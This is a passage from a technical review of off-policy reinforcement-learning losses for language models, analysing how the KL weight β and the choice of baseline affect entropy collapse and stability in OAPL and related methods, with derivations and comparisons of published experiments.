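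The theory's assumptions can also fail on hard prompts. Sakhi and colleagues prove their proposition assuming an interior stationary point, meaning a solution that gives every response some probability, and state the Lambert formula only for positive τ. They extend the formula to negative τ wherever a solution exists on the principal branch. At very small β with right-or-wrong rewards, such a solution exists only if M is at least 1/e, or about 0.37. With groups of four, prompts with a success rate below about 12 percent don't meet this condition.

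Below that threshold, the stationarity equation still has a solution that raises the probability of all correct answers equally, but this solution does not minimise the loss, because moving probability from some correct answers to others would lower it further. This could lead to collapse, but at a success rate of 5 percent it could also happen at β = 0.1.

### Where the unclaimed probability can go

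Even at a success rate of 25 percent, the Lambert solution need not have the lowest loss. If every common response instead takes the density ratio exp(A/β), which fits its average advantage perfectly, these responses have a total probability of 0.63. Assigning the remaining 0.37 to a response that π_old rarely produces adds almost nothing to the loss, because the loss weights each response by its probability under π_old.

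For a wrong response with an old probability of one in a billion, the calculation gives these losses, leaving out the sampling noise that both policies share:

| Policy | β = 0.1 | β = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Lambert solution | 5.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 5.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 37% on one rare wrong response | 6 × 10⁻⁹ | 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

A typical 4,000-token response has a probability far below one in a billion, so no training group is ever likely to contain it. The change would then not affect the loss on the actual data.

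If one wrong text received all of this probability, whole-response entropy would fall by roughly 37 percent, assuming that the correct answers are as varied as the old policy's output. The success rate would be 63 percent instead of nearly 100. If the probability were spread over many texts instead, entropy would not have to fall. The loss does not determine which happens, so the outcome depends on how the network generalises.

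This mechanism probably can't sustain a collapse by itself. A success rate of 63 percent is still an improvement on 25 percent. After the next synchronisation, the favoured text would be common in the behaviour policy's output. It would appear in about 85 percent of groups, receive a negative advantage whenever the group contained a correct answer, and lose probability. At a success rate of 63 percent, the unclaimed share also falls to about 8 percent. For a collapse to last, probability would have to keep moving to new texts, or something else would have to keep moving the policy away from its data.

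### How β limits the downward push

A baseline that is too high can produce such a force. In on-policy training, adding a constant to the baseline does not change the average update. The constant multiplies the average gradient of log π over samples from π, and this average is zero because probabilities sum to one. The average need not be zero over samples from an older policy, so the constant can change the update.

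Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, show that when a method has a KL penalty but no importance weights, the optimal policy can be a stationary point only if the baseline there equals the optimal value V*. They also show that in such methods, lowering a suitable baseline by a constant adds ordinary supervised training on the behaviour policy's responses, which keeps the policy close to its data. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) finds the same effect without a KL penalty, and concludes that guaranteed stability generally requires a baseline as low as the smallest reward, so that no response has a negative weight.

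Raising the baseline has the opposite effect, since it trains the model away from its own earlier responses. A simple case shows why this can run away. Give each response b its own adjustable score, or logit, with probabilities proportional to the exponentials of the scores. If every sampled response receives the same downward push c, the gradient formula in Cao and colleagues changes the score of b in proportion to

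c ( π(b) − π_old(b) )

This is zero immediately after a synchronisation. But once a response has become slightly more likely than it was under π_old, its score rises, which makes it more likely still, while a response that has become slightly less likely keeps losing probability. Probability can then concentrate on a few responses even though none of them received a higher reward.

The squared penalty works against this drift. While the two policies are still close, the combined change is proportional to

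(c − β) π_old(b) log( π(b)/π_old(b) )

Small differences therefore grow when c is larger than β and shrink when c is smaller. In practice, the push differs between responses, and c corresponds to the average push.

For the prompt with a 25 percent success rate and groups of four, the average downward push starts at 0.36 for β = 0.1 and 0.43 for β = 0.001. Both values exceed their β, so the drift can begin in either run, but as with the exact baseline, the push lasts far longer at the smaller β. The push drops to about 0.01 once the wrong answers have lost 5 nats each at β = 0.1, whereas they must lose 577 nats before it fades at β = 0.001.

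A small β also leaves correct answers less protected. In the earlier group with one correct answer, the correct and wrong answers may share much of their wording, so lowering the wrong ones could also lower the correct one's log-probability, say by 10 nats. At β = 0.1, the upward push on the correct answer would then be 1.14, more than the initial push against a wrong one. At β = 0.001, it would be 0.011, about 1 percent of the push against each wrong answer.

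These calculations give a reason why the failure appears at small β, which the sign of τ does not explain. They are simplified, because a language model has no separate score for each response and a training run takes only a limited number of steps between synchronisations. Both this account and the theory of Sakhi and colleagues predict that a baseline closer to the mean reward should help at the same β, so observing that improvement would not favour either one.

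### Error in the estimated normaliser

The calculations so far use average advantages, but an actual update uses a single noisy group. Xu and colleagues bound the error this noise causes. They measure it as the mean squared difference between each response's target log-ratio under the estimated normaliser and its target under the exact one. Their regularisation strength τ corresponds to β here, not to the Lambert multiplier.

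For right-or-wrong rewards, the critical number of samples is around 1/p, where p is the success rate. With fewer samples than that, a group often contains no correct answer, and at small β the bound on the squared error behaves roughly like the smaller of

1/β² and exp(2/β) p/n

where n is the number of samples. The exponential term is enormous even at β = 0.1, so the first term sets the bound, at 100 for β = 0.1 and one million for β = 0.001. With more than about 1/p samples, the bound falls to roughly (1 − p)/(pn), and β drops out of it.

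A group of four samples with a success rate of 25 percent is right at the threshold. Xu and colleagues estimate the normaliser for each response from the other three samples in its group. All three are wrong 42 percent of the time, and the estimated log-normaliser is then 0, while its true value is 8.6 at β = 0.1 or 998.6 at β = 0.001. The root-mean-square error is 5.6 nats at β = 0.1 and 649 nats at β = 0.001.

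These figures overstate how much noisier the first updates after a synchronisation become. Multiplying the errors by β converts them into units of reward and gives 0.56 and 0.65, so those updates are about equally noisy at both values of β. The difference builds up later, because at β = 0.001 the policy can move hundreds of nats towards a wrong target before the penalty stops it.

Xu and colleagues also bound the effect on the success rate, and their bound grows with the error in the log-ratio. At β = 0.001 the bound is far above one, the largest possible loss of success, so it guarantees nothing, but it does not imply a failure either. In simulations at β = 0.05 with success rates from 1 to 20 percent, they found the largest errors where both the success rate and the number of samples were low.

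Leaving a correct response out of its own baseline can greatly raise the log-ratio at which its loss is zero. OAPL includes the response, so the group used for a correct answer's baseline always contains at least one correct answer. If it is the only correct answer among four, its loss is zero at a log-ratio of log 4. The version of Xu and colleagues leaves the response out, so the baseline is 0, the advantage is 1, and the loss is zero at a log-ratio of 1/β, or 1,000 nats at β = 0.001. Many responses cannot rise that far before their probability reaches one. OAPL's largest errors are instead on wrong answers, which it does not penalise when every answer in the group is wrong.

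The change also reverses the Jensen argument. When the baseline is independent of the response's own reward, the average advantage is too high instead of too low, so M is above one and τ is positive. For the same prompt and group size, M is about 29 at β = 0.1 and exp(421) at β = 0.001. This version is in the pessimistic regime by the criterion of Sakhi and colleagues. Yet Xu and colleagues found it highly unstable in training and prone to collapse, even at larger β than they used for the mean-reward version. The sign of τ describes only the average target, and training can evidently fail even when that target is conservative, because individual groups are so noisy.

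Larger groups should reduce this noise. Brantley and colleagues varied the number of responses used to estimate each baseline from 1 to 32 while training a 3-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics. The regression loss fell steadily as the number grew, and accuracy on held-out problems improved up to about eight responses before levelling off. However, they used a value temperature of 0.5, at which a group with no correct answer changes the baseline far less than at 0.001, so eight responses may not be enough in the coupled setting, especially on prompts the model rarely solves.

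## Theory: baselines that soften the target

The coupled log-sum-exp baseline lies close to the best reward in each group, so nearly all of the training signal lowers the probability of wrong answers. The obvious remedy is to lower the baseline. This would not change the average update in on-policy training, but it moves the optimum of OAPL's loss.

### Why a lower baseline moves the optimum

Suppose the baseline for a prompt drops by c. Every advantage rises by c, and the objective gains the term

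c Σ_y π_old(y) log π(y)

This equals −c KL(π_old ‖ π) plus a constant. It is the supervised training on old responses that Cao and colleagues identified, and it moves the best policy closer to π_old.

Once the policy reaches the exponential target, using V* as the baseline gives every response zero weight in the gradient. Any other baseline gives every response the same nonzero weight, and the resulting gradient terms do not cancel when the samples come from an older policy.

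Averaging the stationarity equation, log ρ + τρ = A/β, over π_old shows how far the target moves:

τ = (average advantage)/β + KL(π_old ‖ π)

where π is the solution. A positive τ tempers large advantages. With the exact V*, the average advantage is negative and cancels the KL term, which leaves τ = 0 and the exponential target. A lower baseline raises the average advantage and makes τ positive.

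### The group mean

Moonshot AI trained its large language models Kimi K1.5 and K2 with the group's mean reward as the baseline. At small β, this mean lies well below V*.

With this baseline the average advantage is zero, so τ equals KL(π_old ‖ π). Xu and colleagues derive the resulting policy. Writing Δ(y) for the reward minus the mean reward, and using τ as above, it is

π(y) = π_old(y) exp( Δ(y)/β − W( τ exp(Δ(y)/β) ) )

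This is the Lambert solution in another form. It starts from the exponential rule and subtracts an amount that grows with the advantage. Because τ cannot be negative here, the solution is provably the unique minimiser of the loss, whereas this is not guaranteed for the coupled baseline.

The same policy also maximises

E_{y∼π}[ r(y) ] − β KL(π ‖ π_old) − (βτ/2) χ²(π ‖ π_old)

where χ²(π ‖ π_old) is the average of (ρ − 1)² over π_old. To check this, set the derivative with respect to each density ratio to a common constant:

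r(y) − β log ρ(y) − βτ ρ(y) = constant

Dividing by β gives back the stationarity equation, with the mean reward absorbed into the constant. The χ² penalty grows with the square of the density ratio, so it restrains large increases in the ratio more strongly than the KL penalty does.

For right-or-wrong rewards, Xu and colleagues show that βτ approaches p(1 − p) as β goes to zero, where p is the old policy's success rate. At p = 1/4, βτ is 0.163 for β = 0.1 and 0.187 for β = 0.001. Reducing β from 0.1 to 0.001 therefore cuts the weight on the KL penalty by 99 percent but slightly increases the weight on the χ² penalty.

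Even so, the χ² penalty does not keep wrong answers in the target. When nearly all the probability is on correct answers, raising the success rate by one percentage point raises the χ² penalty by 1 − p points. That leaves a net gain of p points, which only the KL term opposes. The density ratio of wrong answers therefore falls to about exp(−p/β), compared with exp(−1/β)/p for the exponential target.

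The mean is also easier to estimate. With p = 1/4 and three other samples, its standard error in units of reward is 0.25, less than half the error of the log-normaliser estimated from the same samples.

But a lower baseline pushes harder on the sampled correct answers. If one answer in a group of four is correct, that answer has an advantage of 0.75, so its loss is zero at a log-ratio of 7.5 nats for β = 0.1 and 750 nats for β = 0.001, compared with 1.39 nats in both cases under the coupled baseline. Correct answers as a whole cannot gain 750 nats, because their total probability can only quadruple, but a few sampled ones could gain far more than 1.39 nats at the expense of unsampled correct answers. Xu and colleagues likewise note that the sampled targets for correct answers are systematically higher than the population solution.

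Their error bound is lower for the mean only when correct answers are scarce. Once the number of samples exceeds about 1/p, the bound on the squared error is of order one for the estimated normaliser and of order p²/β² for the mean. At p = 1/4 and β = 0.001, the bound for the mean is about 62,500. They suggest scaling the regularisation with each prompt's success rate, but leave this to future work.

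### The mean shifted by β

Sakhi and colleagues lower the baseline a little further and use the advantage

Â_i = r_i − r̄ + β

where r̄ is the group's mean reward. They prove that τ is at least 1 whenever the average advantage is at least β. For a given multiplier τ, the Lambert formula assigns a total probability of

M(τ) = E_{y∼π_old} [ W( τ exp(A(y)/β) ) / τ ]

This total decreases as τ grows, and the solution is the τ at which it equals one. At τ = 1, the expression inside the average is W(exp(u)) with u = A/β, which is convex in u. By Jensen's inequality, the total at τ = 1, M(1), is at least W(exp(1)), which equals 1 because 1 × exp(1) = e. The solution therefore has τ ≥ 1. The averaged equation, τ = 1 + KL(π_old ‖ π), gives the same result directly.

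The guarantee still holds when groups are small, because the advantages in every group average exactly β. This avoids the sampling bias that makes τ negative in the coupled setting.

The shift also adds a training signal to groups whose answers are all right or all wrong, which would otherwise have none. Each answer in such a group gets an advantage of β, so the model trains gently towards the old policy's responses. At β = 0.001, this advantage is tiny compared with those in mixed groups.

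### Decoupled temperatures

In the decoupled setting, the value temperature β_V is much larger than β. Expanding the log-sum-exp baseline for large β_V shows how it approaches the group mean:

V̂ = r̄ + Var(r)/(2β_V) + terms of order 1/β_V²

where Var(r) is the variance of the rewards in the group. This is why Sakhi and colleagues expect decoupling to make τ positive.

When a response is included in its own group mean, its average advantage is (G − 1)/G times the difference between its reward and the expected reward. For groups of four, the factor is 3/4, which has the same effect on the target as raising β by a third.

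The β_V values in use are only moderately large. Ritter and colleagues use β_V = 1, and Brantley and colleagues use β_V = 0.5. At p = 1/4, these give exact baselines of 0.357 and 0.477, both closer to the mean of 0.25 than to the coupled value of 0.9986 at β = 0.001.

Even a small β_V is enough to make τ positive. For p = 1/4, groups of four and β = 0.001, τ becomes positive once β_V exceeds about 0.0015. At that value, the baseline in a group with one correct answer would still be 0.998, and the pushes would be almost the same as in the coupled setting. A positive τ alone is therefore unlikely to explain why decoupling would stabilise training.

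The size of the pushes is a more plausible explanation. For the same prompt and group size, raising β_V from 0.001 to 1 cuts the average downward push after a synchronisation from 0.43 to 0.07. A push of 0.07 is still larger than β, so the runaway drift away from the training data could begin, but it would fade once the wrong answers had lost about 100 nats each, compared with 577 under the coupled baseline. With the group mean, the average push starts at zero, and with the shifted mean it is slightly upward.

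### The profiled intercept of KLPO

KLPO, or KL-Regularized Policy Optimization, is the method that Zhang proposes. It keeps the exponential target and avoids estimating the normaliser. The baseline for each prompt becomes a free number c, and the method chooses the c that minimises the squared loss for the current policy:

c = E_{y∼π_old} [ r(y) − β log( π(y)/π_old(y) ) ] = (mean reward) + β KL(π_old ‖ π)

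Statisticians call this step profiling. When π reaches the exponential target, c equals V*. At p = 1/4, the first part of V* is 0.25 for both β = 0.1 and β = 0.001, and the second part is 0.61 and 0.749 respectively. The Kimi baseline effectively leaves out the second part.

The average advantage under profiling is −β KL(π_old ‖ π), so τ is zero and the target does not soften, but the path to it changes. Right after a synchronisation, the KL term is zero and the baseline is the mean reward. In a group with one correct answer out of four, the pushes start at +0.75 for the correct answer and −0.25 for each wrong one, so the push on the correct answer is as large as those on the three wrong ones combined. The baseline then rises as wrong answers lose probability. The pushes in a group, including the penalty, always sum to zero, which removes the average downward push that causes the drift.

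Small groups also do less harm. In practice, profiling subtracts the group's average of r − β log(π/π_old) from each response's value. Zhang shows that this multiplies the expected loss by (G − 1)/G for a group of G responses and changes nothing else, so the minimiser stays the same. But at β = 0.001, that minimiser still has a gap of 1,000 nats between correct and wrong answers.

Cao and colleagues derive the same baseline from policy gradients and then lower it by a constant δ, which sets τ to exactly δ/β in the averaged equation. With this shift, their guarantee compares the learned policy with any policy that the data cover well, whereas without it the data must cover every policy the model could represent. In their theorem, δ shrinks like one over the square root of the number of prompts. The theorem therefore does not apply to the Kimi baseline, which at p = 1/4 and β = 0.001 stays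 0.75 below V* however much data there is.

Zhang's main proposal applies the same idea to single tokens, which removes the need for groups. The token-level target multiplies each next token's old probability by exp(A/β) and rescales the results to sum to one, where A is how much choosing that token changes the expected reward. A can take intermediate values even when the final reward is only right or wrong. If two tokens lead to a correct answer 60 and 59 percent of the time, a β of 0.001 multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by about 22,000 in favour of the first. The token-level target can therefore lose diversity at small β in a way that the response-level target does not. Zhang leaves large-scale experiments to future work.

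### How much softening is left at small β

The table compares the targets for a prompt with a success rate of 1/4, using exact averages and ignoring the finite-group factor.

| Baseline | Density ratio, correct (β = 0.1) | Density ratio, wrong (β = 0.1) | Success rate of the target (β = 0.1) | Log-ratio, wrong (β = 0.001, nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact V* or profiled intercept | 4.00 | 0.0002 | 99.99% | −998.6 |
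| Log-sum-exp with β_V = 1 | 3.92 | 0.027 | 98.0% | −357 |
| Mean | 3.78 | 0.073 | 94.5% | −250 |
| Mean shifted by β | 3.52 | 0.16 | 88.0% | −249 |

The softening is clear at β = 0.1, where the exponential target practically eliminates wrong answers while the shifted mean leaves them 12 percent of the probability. At β = 0.001 all four targets give correct answers a density ratio of 4.00, and even the softest gives wrong answers a ratio below 10⁻¹⁰⁸, so the targets would be indistinguishable in a sample of any realistic size.

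The loss still requires a smaller change in the network's outputs. In a wrong answer of 4,096 tokens, the mean baseline lowers each token's log-probability by 0.06 nats on average, whereas the exponential target requires a reduction of 0.24 nats. If correct and wrong answers share much of their wording, the smaller change should do less damage to the correct ones.

At β = 0.001, the target stays soft only on prompts that the old policy almost never solves. If the old policy solves a prompt once in a thousand attempts, the target is correct 74 percent of the time under the mean baseline and almost 100 percent of the time under the exponential rule. Groups of four or eight answers will rarely include a correct one for such a prompt, so these prompts contribute little to training.

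### The link to χ²-regularised preference optimisation

The mixed penalty first appeared in work on human preferences. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) studies training on a fixed set of response pairs in which people marked the better one. A common method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), treats β times the log-ratio as an implicit reward and fits it to these choices. The model can then drift towards responses that the data barely cover, and its quality falls.

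Their remedy, χPO, replaces log ρ in DPO's loss with ρ + log ρ. With unlimited data, the resulting policy is the Lambert solution with τ = 1. They choose the χ² divergence because it limits the reward estimate's error on the new policy's responses. If the estimate has a root-mean-square error of e on the old policy's responses, its average error on the new policy's responses is at most e √(1 + χ²). The KL divergence gives no comparable limit.

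Huang and colleagues prove that χPO competes with any policy that the data cover well, provided the model can represent the target and its implicit rewards are bounded. The proof still holds if the KL term has a positive weight smaller than that of the χ² term. In the notation used here, that means τ ≥ 1, the range that Sakhi and colleagues ensure with their shift. The theorem concerns preference pairs, so it gives no direct guarantee for OAPL.

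Huang and colleagues also compare how much the probability of a single response can rise under each penalty. For rewards between 0 and R, the density ratio is at most of order 1 + R/β under the mixed penalty, but can reach order exp(R/β) under the KL penalty alone. With R = 1 and β = 0.001, these limits are about 1,000 and exp(1000).

Xu and colleagues reply that these worst-case limits are of little use for right-or-wrong rewards, because the KL limit ignores the normaliser, which also grows as β shrinks. With p = 1/4, no density ratio can exceed 4 under either penalty, so both limits are far too high. The penalties do differ in how fast wrong answers disappear, but at β = 0.001 χPO's own target suppresses them almost as much as the exponential target does. With τ = 1, the log-ratio of wrong answers is −994.6 nats under χPO's target and −998.6 under the exponential one.

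The limits matter when a rare response scores slightly above the rest. Suppose a grader overrates one response by 0.01, all the others tie, and the old policy produces the overrated one once in a million samples. At β = 0.001, the exponential target makes it about 21,600 times as likely as before. The mean baseline reduces this factor to about 1,600 and the shifted mean to 9, although the two baselines differ by only 0.001. Softer baselines can therefore greatly reduce the effect of small errors in graded rewards, even at a β where they barely change the target for right-or-wrong rewards.

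## Controlled experiments: varying β, lag and the baseline

Sakhi and colleagues trained the same model with two baselines at β = 0.001 and got very different results. The target alone does not seem to explain the difference, because when rewards are right-or-wrong, replacing the exponential target with a softer one at this β hardly changes which answers the target contains.

### The β sweep

They trained Qwen3-8B on DeepScaleR, a collection of mathematics problems. The model generated four answers to each problem, each at most 4,096 tokens long. The optimiser was AdamW with a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, and the policy lag was 32. At each of three values of β (0.1, 0.01 and 0.001), they compared OAPL's coupled log-sum-exp baseline with their own baseline, the group mean shifted by β.

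During training, they tracked the average entropy of the generated text and the average accuracy on a held-out mixture of four sets of mathematics problems (Minerva, AIME 2025, AMC 2023 and BRUMO).

With the shifted mean, training was stable at all three values of β. OAPL became unstable when β was small. Its entropy collapsed rapidly and its accuracy suffered, while the shifted mean maintained higher entropy at the same β and kept improving. Sakhi and colleagues present these results as training curves and give no table of final scores.

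The two versions use the same loss and the same penalty and differ only in the advantage. For a group with one correct answer out of four, the advantages are:

| β | Coupled OAPL, correct | Coupled OAPL, wrong | Shifted mean, correct | Shifted mean, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +0.139 | −0.861 | +0.850 | −0.150 |
| 0.01 | +0.014 | −0.986 | +0.760 | −0.240 |
| 0.001 | +0.001 | −0.999 | +0.751 | −0.249 |

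Lowering β from 0.1 to 0.001 makes the penalty on the log-ratio a hundred times weaker but changes OAPL's advantages little, since they are already lopsided at 0.1. At β = 0.001, the log-probability of each token in a wrong answer must fall by about 0.24 nats before the penalty offsets the advantage, and 32 small updates may not lower it that much. The penalty therefore probably had very little effect at the smallest β.

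It had just as little effect on the shifted mean, which did not collapse. In this experiment, the failure required both a small β and a baseline close to the best reward in the group.

Sakhi and colleagues instead say their method is less sensitive to small β because it tempers large advantages, which the exponential target would amplify. But a correct answer can barely score above the coupled baseline, so it has no large advantage to temper. With the shifted mean, a correct answer's advantage is 751 times β at β = 0.001. Tempering may matter for the shifted mean's stability, but it doesn't explain why coupled OAPL failed.

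Changing the baseline simultaneously makes the Lambert multiplier τ positive, removes the net downward push on the sampled responses, and moves much of the training signal from wrong answers to correct ones. AdamW rescales gradients by their recent size, so the balance between correct and wrong answers probably matters more than the overall size of the advantages.

An extra run could separate the effect of τ's sign from the effects of the other two changes. With β = 0.001 and a value temperature of 0.002, τ would be positive for a prompt with a 25 percent success rate, according to the theory, but the advantages in the group above would still be +0.003 and −0.997. Most of the instability should disappear if the sign of τ causes it, but the run should still collapse if the downward push is the cause.

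The experiment also doesn't test OAPL as Ritter and colleagues, its developers, use it. They decoupled the temperatures, which brings the advantages much closer to those computed with the shifted mean. Sakhi and colleagues expect decoupling to restore stability, but they trained neither a decoupled version nor one with the plain group mean. The collapse is therefore evidence against the coupled loss at small β, but provides little evidence about OAPL at its published settings.

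The small batch size is another reason for caution. Each of four GPUs processed one prompt, so each update used 16 responses unless the team accumulated gradients over several passes. If the model solves 5 percent of attempts at each prompt, all 16 responses are wrong in about 44 percent of updates. Coupled OAPL then gets no reward signal, and the remaining updates use only a few correct answers. Larger batches might have kept the same loss stable for longer.

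The length limit may have mattered too. Qwen3-8B often reasons at length, and the 4,096-token limit can cut it off before it answers. If the verifier marked those responses wrong, a loss that mainly suppresses wrong answers would often have been suppressing long ones.

Sakhi and colleagues tested one model and one group size, and they don't state the number of random seeds or training steps in the text. The failure of coupled OAPL could be due to a single unlucky run, but this is less likely because it also failed in their second experiment.

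### The lag sweep

The second experiment set the lag L to 32, 128 and 256. The shifted mean kept a reasonable entropy, reached a higher reward than OAPL, and remained more stable than OAPL as the lag grew. OAPL was very sensitive to stale data. Its entropy either collapsed or grew unstably, depending on the lag, and in both cases its reward became lower or erratic.

The growth in entropy is hard to reconcile with the claim that OAPL's target is too sharp, because a policy approaching such a target should lose entropy whatever the lag. A net downward push on the probability of the sampled responses can either lower or raise entropy. Entropy falls if the displaced probability gathers on a few texts and rises if it spreads over many poor ones, and reward suffers in both cases. This is only an interpretation, since nobody has examined what the high-entropy model wrote.

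A longer lag also gives the drift from a bad update more time to grow, because new samples can correct it only after the next synchronisation. At L = 256, the model can keep moving in the same direction for eight times as long as at L = 32. The sweep doesn't separate this effect from the effect of older data, because both grow with L.

Sakhi and colleagues do not state which β they used in the lag sweep. They remark that learning at large lags requires a small β, which suggests that they used one. If so, the run at L = 32 may also be one of the runs in the β sweep. They did not test several values of β at each lag, so it is unknown whether a larger β would have stabilised OAPL at L = 256 or only stopped it from learning.

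It is also unclear whether the entropy curves describe the policy in training or the behaviour policy. If they describe the behaviour policy, the curves at L = 256 could be up to 256 updates behind the model in training.

### The mean against the estimated normaliser

Xu and colleagues ran a similar comparison at a larger scale. They fitted log-ratios either to the exponential target, with its normaliser estimated from the group, or to the reward minus the group mean. Both versions leave each response out of its own baseline and use the same penalty, data and rest of the loss.

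They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, a mixture-of-experts model that uses only part of its network for each token, on about 17,000 mathematics problems. In each round, they collected 16 responses to each of 512 prompts and split the responses into 16 mini-batches, so the last update used data from a policy 15 updates old. They trained the smaller model for 495 rounds (7,920 updates) and the larger one for 300. The learning rate was the same as that of Sakhi and colleagues, but each update used 512 responses, 32 times as many as Sakhi and colleagues appear to have used.

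The reward scale and length normalisation both affect the comparison of β values. Rewards were +1 for correct answers and −1 for wrong ones. This gap is twice that between rewards of 1 and 0, so a β of 0.01 here acts like 0.005 on that scale. Each response's loss was also divided by the response's length, which reduced the weight of each token in a long response but did not change the target log-ratio for the whole response.

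The baselines were GRPO, a widely used policy-gradient method that compares the responses in a group and clips density ratios, and an on-policy version that sampled new responses for every update. Scores are average percentage accuracies over 32 attempts per problem on two years of the AIME, an American school competition.

| Model | Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
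| 7B | GRPO, stale data | 17.08 | 10.52 | 13.80 |
| 7B | On-policy gradient | 18.65 | 18.33 | 18.49 |
| 7B | Mean baseline, β = 0.005 | 19.69 | 19.48 | 19.58 |
| 7B | Mean baseline, β = 0.01 | 17.60 | 17.50 | 17.55 |
| 7B | Mean baseline, β = 0.02 | 22.50 | 16.67 | 19.58 |
| 30B | GRPO, stale data | 36.56 | 27.92 | 32.24 |
| 30B | Mean baseline, β = 0.01 | 50.00 | 35.10 | 42.55 |
| 30B | Mean baseline, β = 0.1 | 50.83 | 37.19 | 44.01 |

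With the mean baseline, scores do not clearly depend on β. On the 7B model, the smallest and largest values of β give the same score and the middle value gives a score two points lower, which looks more like noise than a trend. On the 30B model, reducing β tenfold lowered the score by 1.5 points. Neither model showed anything like the collapse that Sakhi and colleagues saw with coupled OAPL, although the smallest β here, 0.0025 on the scale of 0-or-1 rewards, is still larger than the smallest they used.

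The 7B model also scored better than the comparison methods when a problem counted as solved if any of 32 attempts was correct. A collapsed policy gains little from extra attempts because it keeps writing nearly the same answer, so this result suggests that the model had kept some useful diversity.

The gains over GRPO do not all come from the regression loss. GSPO, a policy-gradient method that clips the density ratio of the whole response, averaged 43.96 on the 30B model, almost the same as the mean baseline's 44.01. On the 7B model it scored only 13.75. The mean baseline's clearest advantage over on-policy training was speed. It processed each token 4.6 times as fast because large batches make generation more efficient.

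The version with the estimated normaliser was unstable even at a much larger β, so a small β was probably not the main cause. The advantages suggest what was. For a group of 16 with rewards of ±1 and β = 0.1, they are:

| Correct answers in the group | Estimated normaliser, correct | Estimated normaliser, wrong | Mean, correct | Mean, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.00 | −1.73 | +2.00 | −0.13 |
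| 2 | +0.27 | −1.80 | +1.87 | −0.27 |
| 4 | +0.16 | −1.87 | +1.60 | −0.53 |

The estimated normaliser makes the signal erratic. A lone correct answer gets an advantage of 2.00, but a second correct answer in the group cuts this to 0.27. With the mean as the baseline, the same change only lowers it to 1.87. The normaliser also makes the average advantage negative, at −1.5 per response when one answer is correct, whereas advantages computed with the mean always sum to zero.

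Either the noise or the downward push could have caused the instability, and the comparison alone cannot separate them. The β sweep offers a hint, since coupled OAPL collapsed there too, although it never gives a lone correct answer a large advantage at small β. The two failing versions have opposite signs of τ in theory, but both have a baseline that is usually close to the best reward and a strong net push against the sampled responses. The downward push is therefore a better candidate than the sign of τ, but this inference is tentative because the two experiments differ in many other ways.

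Xu and colleagues also measured how far the policy had moved by the end of each round, using the lowest log-ratio in the last mini-batch between the trained policy and the policy that had generated the responses. The drop in this ratio was smaller with the mean baseline and grew as accuracy improved, as their theory predicts. But this doesn't show that either version had reached its target. A wrong answer in a group with one correct answer starts with an advantage of −1.73 under the estimated normaliser and −0.13 under the mean, so the first few updates would already produce the same ordering.

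### The value temperature in A*-PO

The evidence so far favours a low baseline, but an ablation by Brantley and colleagues appears to favour a higher one. They varied only the value temperature β_V of A*-PO, from infinity, where the baseline is the mean reward, down to 1/8. For a prompt with two correct answers out of eight, the baseline rises from 0.25 at infinity to 0.48 at β_V = 1/2 and 0.83 at 1/8.

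As β_V fell to 1/8, the baseline rose, and training reward and accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, both increased steadily. A smaller β_V made the regression loss higher at the start of training but lower at the end. A β_V below 1/8 could put the baseline out of the model's reach, but this is the paper's untested prediction.

The source of the data largely explains the apparent conflict with the other experiments. A*-PO samples new responses from the current policy and makes only a few updates on each batch. *f-Trajectory Balance* (2026) explains that, on samples from the current policy, the average gradient of a squared log-ratio loss equals that of a KL divergence to the target. The baseline then affects only the noise in the updates, and A*-PO has a lot of noise to remove because it uses a single response per prompt.

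A baseline reduces noise well when it is close to the current policy's success rate. A*-PO computes its baseline once, from the starting model, but the success rate keeps rising during training. A baseline set above the starting model's average will therefore be closer to the success rate later in training, which would also explain why the loss began higher and ended lower.

A measurement by Brantley and colleagues fits this account. The trained models' single-attempt accuracy ended up between the starting model's chance of solving a problem in four attempts and its chance in eight. As β_V approaches zero, the baseline becomes the best reward among eight responses, which on average equals the chance of success in eight attempts. That is slightly higher than the trained models' accuracy, so Brantley and colleagues' warning is reasonable.

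The A*-PO result does not show that a high baseline is safe in OAPL, because OAPL trains on older responses, and with those the baseline changes the average update. Even the lowest value temperature in the ablation was also 125 times A*-PO's β, which is far from the coupled setting.

### Related sweeps in policy-gradient training

The ideal follow-up would vary β and β_V separately on stale data, with several seeds for each pair of values. The closest available evidence comes from experiments with policy-gradient methods, which use different losses but vary one of the two factors.

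Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, study the baseline on its own. Their loss multiplies the log-probability of each old response by its reward minus an adjustable baseline, with no penalty on the log-ratio. Lowering the baseline shifts weight from failures to successes. They prove that the policy improves if the baseline is below the old policy's expected reward. The shifted mean meets this condition on average, by a margin of β. The coupled log-sum-exp baseline is above the group mean whenever a group contains both correct and wrong answers, so the guarantee does not cover it.

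*ReToolSQL* (2026) tested a KL penalty while training Gemma 4 E4B Instruct, a small open model, to write database queries. One run had no penalty, and the other used β = 0.005 for 40 steps, 0.001 for the next 40 and zero after that. Entropy fell from 0.40 to 0.10 without the penalty and to 0.20 with it. The run without a penalty stalled within 40 steps, while the other was still learning after step 100 and ended about 2 percent more accurate.

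In other settings, much stronger penalties did not keep training stable. *ARMOR* continued training from a point where the model had begun to over-optimise, and its runs with β up to 0.1 improved briefly and then became unstable. *Stable Asynchrony* (2026) subtracted a KL penalty with β = 0.001 from the reward while training Qwen2-1.5B on school mathematics with very stale data. The run still collapsed, and its best accuracy was lower than without the penalty.

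These β values are not directly comparable with OAPL's, because the penalties use different reference models and enter the loss differently. Still, the results do not suggest a universal threshold below which training fails. A β of 0.001 was part of a schedule that helped in one case but was no use in another, and 0.1 was too weak in a third.

*ReToolSQL* also shows that low entropy does not always mean poor learning. The entropy of its larger model, which has 31 billion parameters, started at 0.17 and fell to between 0.02 and 0.08, below the level of about 0.10 at which the small model had stalled. With the penalty schedule, the larger model's accuracy still improved throughout training, though by less than the small model's.

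## Training runs that stayed stable at small β

Coupled OAPL collapsed at β = 0.001 when Sakhi and colleagues tested it, but two earlier groups had trained models successfully at the same β with a much larger value temperature.

### OAPL on competition mathematics

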